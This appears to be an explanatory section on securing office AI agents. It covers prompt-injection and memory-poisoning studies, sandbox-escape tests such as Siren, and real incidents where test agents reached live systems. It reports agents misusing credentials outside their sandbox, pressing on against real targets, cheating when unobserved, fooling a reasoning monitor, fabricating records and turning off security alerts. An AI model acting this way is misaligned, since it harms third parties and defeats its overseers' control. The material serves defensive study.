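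Tests by outside companies can produce much worse results. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), produced for the security company Alice, tested eight models as office agents in 147 hostile scenarios. It reports that every leading model failed in most of them. Alice sells AI security, so it benefits from alarming results, as model developers benefit from reassuring ones. But its scenarios are closer to the clerk's work than a coding test is, so the shop shouldn't assume that a near-zero hijacking rate in Claude Code would hold for an agent handling its mailbox.

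### Tests of a model and tests of its safeguards

A model can fail a test without the surrounding product failing, because a filter or an action check may stop the attack later. The main tests differ in how much of that protection was present:

| Test | Protection in place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | The model alone, with vendors' filters off | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| MUZZLE, with GPT-4o | The model in a browser agent without injection defences | 18 of 55 runs |
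| Shade, against Beam | The model in Gray Swan's scaffolding or the agent program OpenClaw | A working attack in most scenarios |
| Reflection's fixed attack, against Beam | The model alone, then with a written policy | 3.1%, then 0.3% |
| Trajectory Labs, checks off | The model in Claude Code or Codex | 0.09% for Claude, 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Trajectory Labs, checks on | The model with the product's automatic review | 0% for Claude, 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

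Anthropic has published a similar comparison for an older model, Opus 4.5, in its browser extension. An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The safeguards cut the success rate by about four-fifths, proportionally more than Codex's Auto-review did, though the attacks were different.

Even the tests with checks on include only the model and the product's automatic review. They leave out other controls the shop could use, such as a token that can't send mail, a fixed list of recipients or a limit on how many records can change. These controls limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they don't make it less likely to follow the hidden paragraph, so they wouldn't lower the hijack rate. To measure their effect, the shop would have to count stolen lists and wrong addresses instead.

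### One attempt and a hundred

An agent with persistent access gives attackers more than one chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.5% per attempt, the lowest rate in the public competition, the chance of at least one success is 5% over ten attempts and 39% over a hundred. Only hostile messages count as attempts. If the shop received one a week, the chance over a year would be about 23%.

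Real attack attempts aren't independent, and Gray Swan's benchmark results for several Claude models show how much this matters. The Decoder reports Opus 4.5's results in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The model scored worse on this benchmark than in the competition because the benchmark uses what The Decoder calls very strong attacks.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Prediction if independent |
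|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rates are lower than predicted, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If an attack always works in one scenario out of 200 and never in the rest, its average success rate is 0.5%, but a hundred attempts in the same scenario are no more likely to succeed than one. The shop doesn't know which kind of scenario it has, and if it has a vulnerable one, the average greatly understates the risk.

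Repeated attempts can also be more dangerous than the formula predicts, because attackers improve their wording and reuse what works. In the public competition, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. Successes against a few models also rose sharply when someone found a template that worked widely.

The shop can limit how many attempts attackers get even if it can't change the model. It could run the agent once a day on messages from known customers instead of leaving it connected to the whole mailbox. Staff could also pause the agent after the first detected injection, since the attacker may soon send a better one.

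### Injections that stay in memory

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an injection can outlast a session by staying in the agent's notes. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues tested four models in two current agent systems that store rules and knowledge in files. They planted instructions to steal credentials, use tools without permission or promote a brand, then checked how the agents behaved over several sessions.

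The planted instructions affected both the current session and later ones, although the success rate varied widely between models and attack sequences. Sometimes a model refused to carry out an instruction but left it in the memory file. The instruction could then take effect in a later session or when a weaker model used the same file. In case studies, some agents removed the planted text or added security rules, while others moved risky instructions to a more trusted location.

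A test that stops at the end of the first session would count such a refusal as a failed attack. *MemHarmBench* (2026) therefore records separately whether the agent encountered the instruction, whether the instruction stayed in memory and whether it influenced a later decision. These separate results also help developers choose a remedy. If instructions often stay in memory, developers need to control what the agent can save, even if the agent seldom acts on them.

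An attacker may need only one conversation or message to plant an entry in an agent's memory. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack with two parts: text that makes the memory system retrieve the entry when a chosen subject comes up, and a command designed to work in many contexts. The researchers used harmless target outputs and mostly synthetic data, so their experiments show that the method works but not how often it would succeed against real agents.

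In the shop, the agent could save the hidden paragraph as a note about where to send copies of address changes. It would then read the attacker's instruction every week, which adds attempts to the calculation above without further effort by the attacker. Starting each session in a new sandbox doesn't help if the developer copies the old memory into it. The clerk's task doesn't depend on anything from previous weeks, so the simplest protection is to run it without memory.

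### Google's imitation of the web

Researchers can't safely plant injections on real websites and send agents to them, so they build imitations. A model may notice that it is in a test and behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation of its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such a result together with the findings on models' awareness of being evaluated.

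Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a more realistic test environment for Chrome's auto browse feature, with thousands of simulated sites, including shops, social media feeds and local service marketplaces. When the agent opens what appears to be the real address of a well-known site, the sandbox redirects the connection to a local program that serves the imitation.

Chrome would normally detect this as an attack, because the local program can't prove that it is the real site. Google therefore installs its own certificate authority in the test browser, so the browser accepts the certificates that the local program creates for each site on demand. This works only because Google controls the sandbox, and it doesn't weaken Chrome on users' computers.

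Other agents build the imitation sites. One writes a specification, another writes the code, and several critics click through the result and report faults. Google found that the agent under test often noticed subtle cues when a site seemed static or unfinished, so the critics look for broken forms and missing features as well as programming errors.

Google's test system can add an injection to any page at any step of a task, in visible text, an image, a label for screen readers or the response from a website's tool. It can test whether an agent that resists an obvious instruction on the first page also resists a less obvious one after twenty ordinary steps. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study of seven browsers used a few simple pages, which were enough to test whether an agent could read another site's frame.

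Every run starts from the same clean state, so nothing carries over from one run to the next. Engineers need this to repeat a test and compare two versions of a safeguard. To test an injection that is stored in the agent's memory and takes effect in a later run, they would have to preserve that memory between runs.

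## How agents behave when a sandbox has a gap

An agent can also leave its sandbox when nobody is attacking it, because something outside would help it finish its task. Anthropic has seen its Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox for this reason. It notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around a restriction.

Suppose the clerk's agent can't update a locked customer account. Its sandbox should hide the rest of the clerk's computer, but a settings mistake leaves one outside folder visible, and that folder contains an administrator's database password. The agent might only look in the folder, or it might use the password. Using the password is much worse, so a useful test has to count the two separately.

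### How Siren tempts a model

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic published on 24 November. O'Rahilly and Kaviani built 26 weakened sandboxes, ranging from light restrictions to full virtual machines. Each has a configuration mistake or a publicly known flaw that is easy to find, because Siren measures whether a model will use a gap, not whether it can find one. A second sandbox with no internet connection surrounds each weakened one, so an escape does no damage.

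Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes tests in which a model gets a routine system administration task that is sometimes impossible to finish inside the sandbox. Something that would help is available outside it, such as a file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. The prompts urge the model to search thoroughly, stress what is at stake or add urgency, but never give it permission to leave. Claude wrote and tested the prompts, and other models acting as judges discarded any that were unrealistic or authorised an escape.

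Anthropic ran six Claude models through more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards in its products. It recorded three things:

- **Reaching outside:** the model looked at something beyond the sandbox, or tried to.
- **Use:** it used what it found there.
- **Misaligned use:** it used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows.

Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Two earlier models had much higher rates of misaligned use, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. A Russian news report, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), gives the 0.6% to 1.6% range as the rate of escape attempts, which makes the recent models look much more obedient than they were.

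In a typical case of misuse, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it after concluding that its task allowed this. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the researchers interpret this as the model prioritizing its task over security. The clerk's agent could misuse the administrator's password in the same way.

Anthropic warns that the rates don't estimate how often its models leave a sandbox in ordinary use. Every scenario had a gap that was easy to find and wording meant to tempt the model. That wording, particularly requests to search more widely, may have caused some of the escapes, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*. A clerk could easily write a similar request, such as "look everywhere for her new address".

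Comparing models is more informative, but Anthropic can't fully explain the differences between them. The company attributes part of the improvement to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this isn't enough to explain Mythos 5.2's behavior.

### Models that suspect a test

The recent models may have behaved well partly because they treated the scenarios as possible tests. They mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two earlier models. Anthropic doesn't know whether treating scenarios as possible tests made the models more cautious or whether training produced both behaviors.

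A small outside experiment suggests that an agent can behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat on its task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same statement only reduced cheating from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

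OpenAI found the opposite effect. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised Codex records. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8% when they thought they had to resist injected instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an injection. The test only approximately matched real use.

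O'Rahilly has also said that other Anthropic experiments suggest Claude may keep to limits better when it believes a situation is real. So Siren's rates could be too low or too high for an agent that thinks it is doing ordinary work. cheema (2026) criticises the company for leaving this question unanswered in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored high for awareness of being tested, but gives little indication of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour.

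### Rules, reports and a filter

Anthropic then tried three ways to keep the models inside, without repairing the sandboxes:

| Measure | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the sandbox and six rules in the system prompt | Models reached outside 68% to 96% less often | Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter of scenarios |
| A tool for reporting a gap | The rate of reaching outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points | Even with a second tool that showed earlier reports, recent models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios |
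| Auto mode's classifier | It blocked the first command towards the bait in 96% to 100% of the recorded cases of misuse | Anthropic had tuned it on the same cases and tested only shell commands |

The rules forbid the agent from reading files on the host computer outside its workspace, using credentials that don't belong to the task, or sending data to destinations that aren't permitted. The agent must stop and tell someone if the task requires access it doesn't have. With these rules, the recent models reached outside the sandbox in at most about 2% of scenarios.

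The result for Mythos 5 is less reassuring. If the rules cut its rate by at least 68% and the rate was still nearly a quarter, it must have reached outside the sandbox in about 70% of scenarios or more without them. The same few lines of rules can therefore be adequate for one model and far too weak for another.

With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. But two of the models also completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks they could have done inside the sandbox. In the shop, the agent might sometimes stop to report a problem when it could have updated the address.

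The zeros may also overstate how well the classifier works, since it had been adjusted to these scenarios. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned the classifier could miss more in new scenarios, and that none of the measures replaces fixing the sandbox.

### Four incidents with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which agents reached real systems. In August the company found a fourth, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

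All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had noticed. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model could attack. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests.

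| Model | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including a database with several hundred rows of production data | It recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen outside systems that ran malicious software it had published, and a security company's live database | It briefly suspected that the internet was real, then decided it was simulated |
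| An internal research model | A company's application in an unrelated cloud account | It eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

These sandboxes were misconfigured, so the models could reach the internet without defeating any barrier. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and accessed Hugging Face's production systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, where the model took unauthorized actions but investigators found no real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

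The distinction affects what an operator should fix, because stronger isolation doesn't close an internet connection that nobody knows about.

### Why the false description mattered

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were offline and seemed to believe it. It revised that view in September and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their task.

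Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence of real systems only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge this, but its actions didn't change significantly. When a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route to publishing the software, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

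A reminder of the task's limits worked well only while it was recent. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

That result seems to conflict with Siren, where rules in the system prompt worked well. A likely explanation is that Siren's models had the rules from the start, whereas Mythos 5 got the reminder while already carrying out a plan. The shop should therefore state the limits before the agent begins. If staff later find the agent outside its sandbox, they should stop the process instead of sending it a message.

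In a later test, a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. This failure supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifiers. Those classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise but still often took severely harmful actions. Mythos 5 did so in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The company has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate the incidents.

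### What an operator can check

The clerk's agent has no instructions to attack anyone, but the shop could make the same mistake with its network. An administrator may assume the settings limit the sandbox to the mail service and the database. The administrator can check by testing the connection from inside the sandbox, with each tool the agent has, before giving the agent any real data. The administrator should repeat the test whenever someone changes the sandbox or adds a tool.

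Anthropic says that measures such as checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring logs live could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. The shop can't count on the organisations whose systems its agent reaches to notice. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to contact by July had not detected the activity. The agent's instructions should also match the test results, because an agent falsely told it is offline has a reason to treat real systems as imitations.

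Next, an administrator can search the sandbox's files, settings and shared folders for passwords and tokens, and remove any that the task doesn't need.

The search should cover more than passwords, because an agent can learn more from a sandbox than the builders expect. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent that worked out which organisation was running it, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. The agent also inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

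The agent also needs a way to report a gap or a missing permission. In the shop, this could be a tool that sends the administrator a short message and pauses the affected part of the task. The administrator can then block access to the visible folder before the next session, and the clerk can ask someone with the right access to update the locked account.

These reports can't replace independent monitoring. OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks and fabricated records without telling the user. In an earlier case at the company, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too. The administrator should therefore keep the sandbox's network log and alerts where the agent can't change them.
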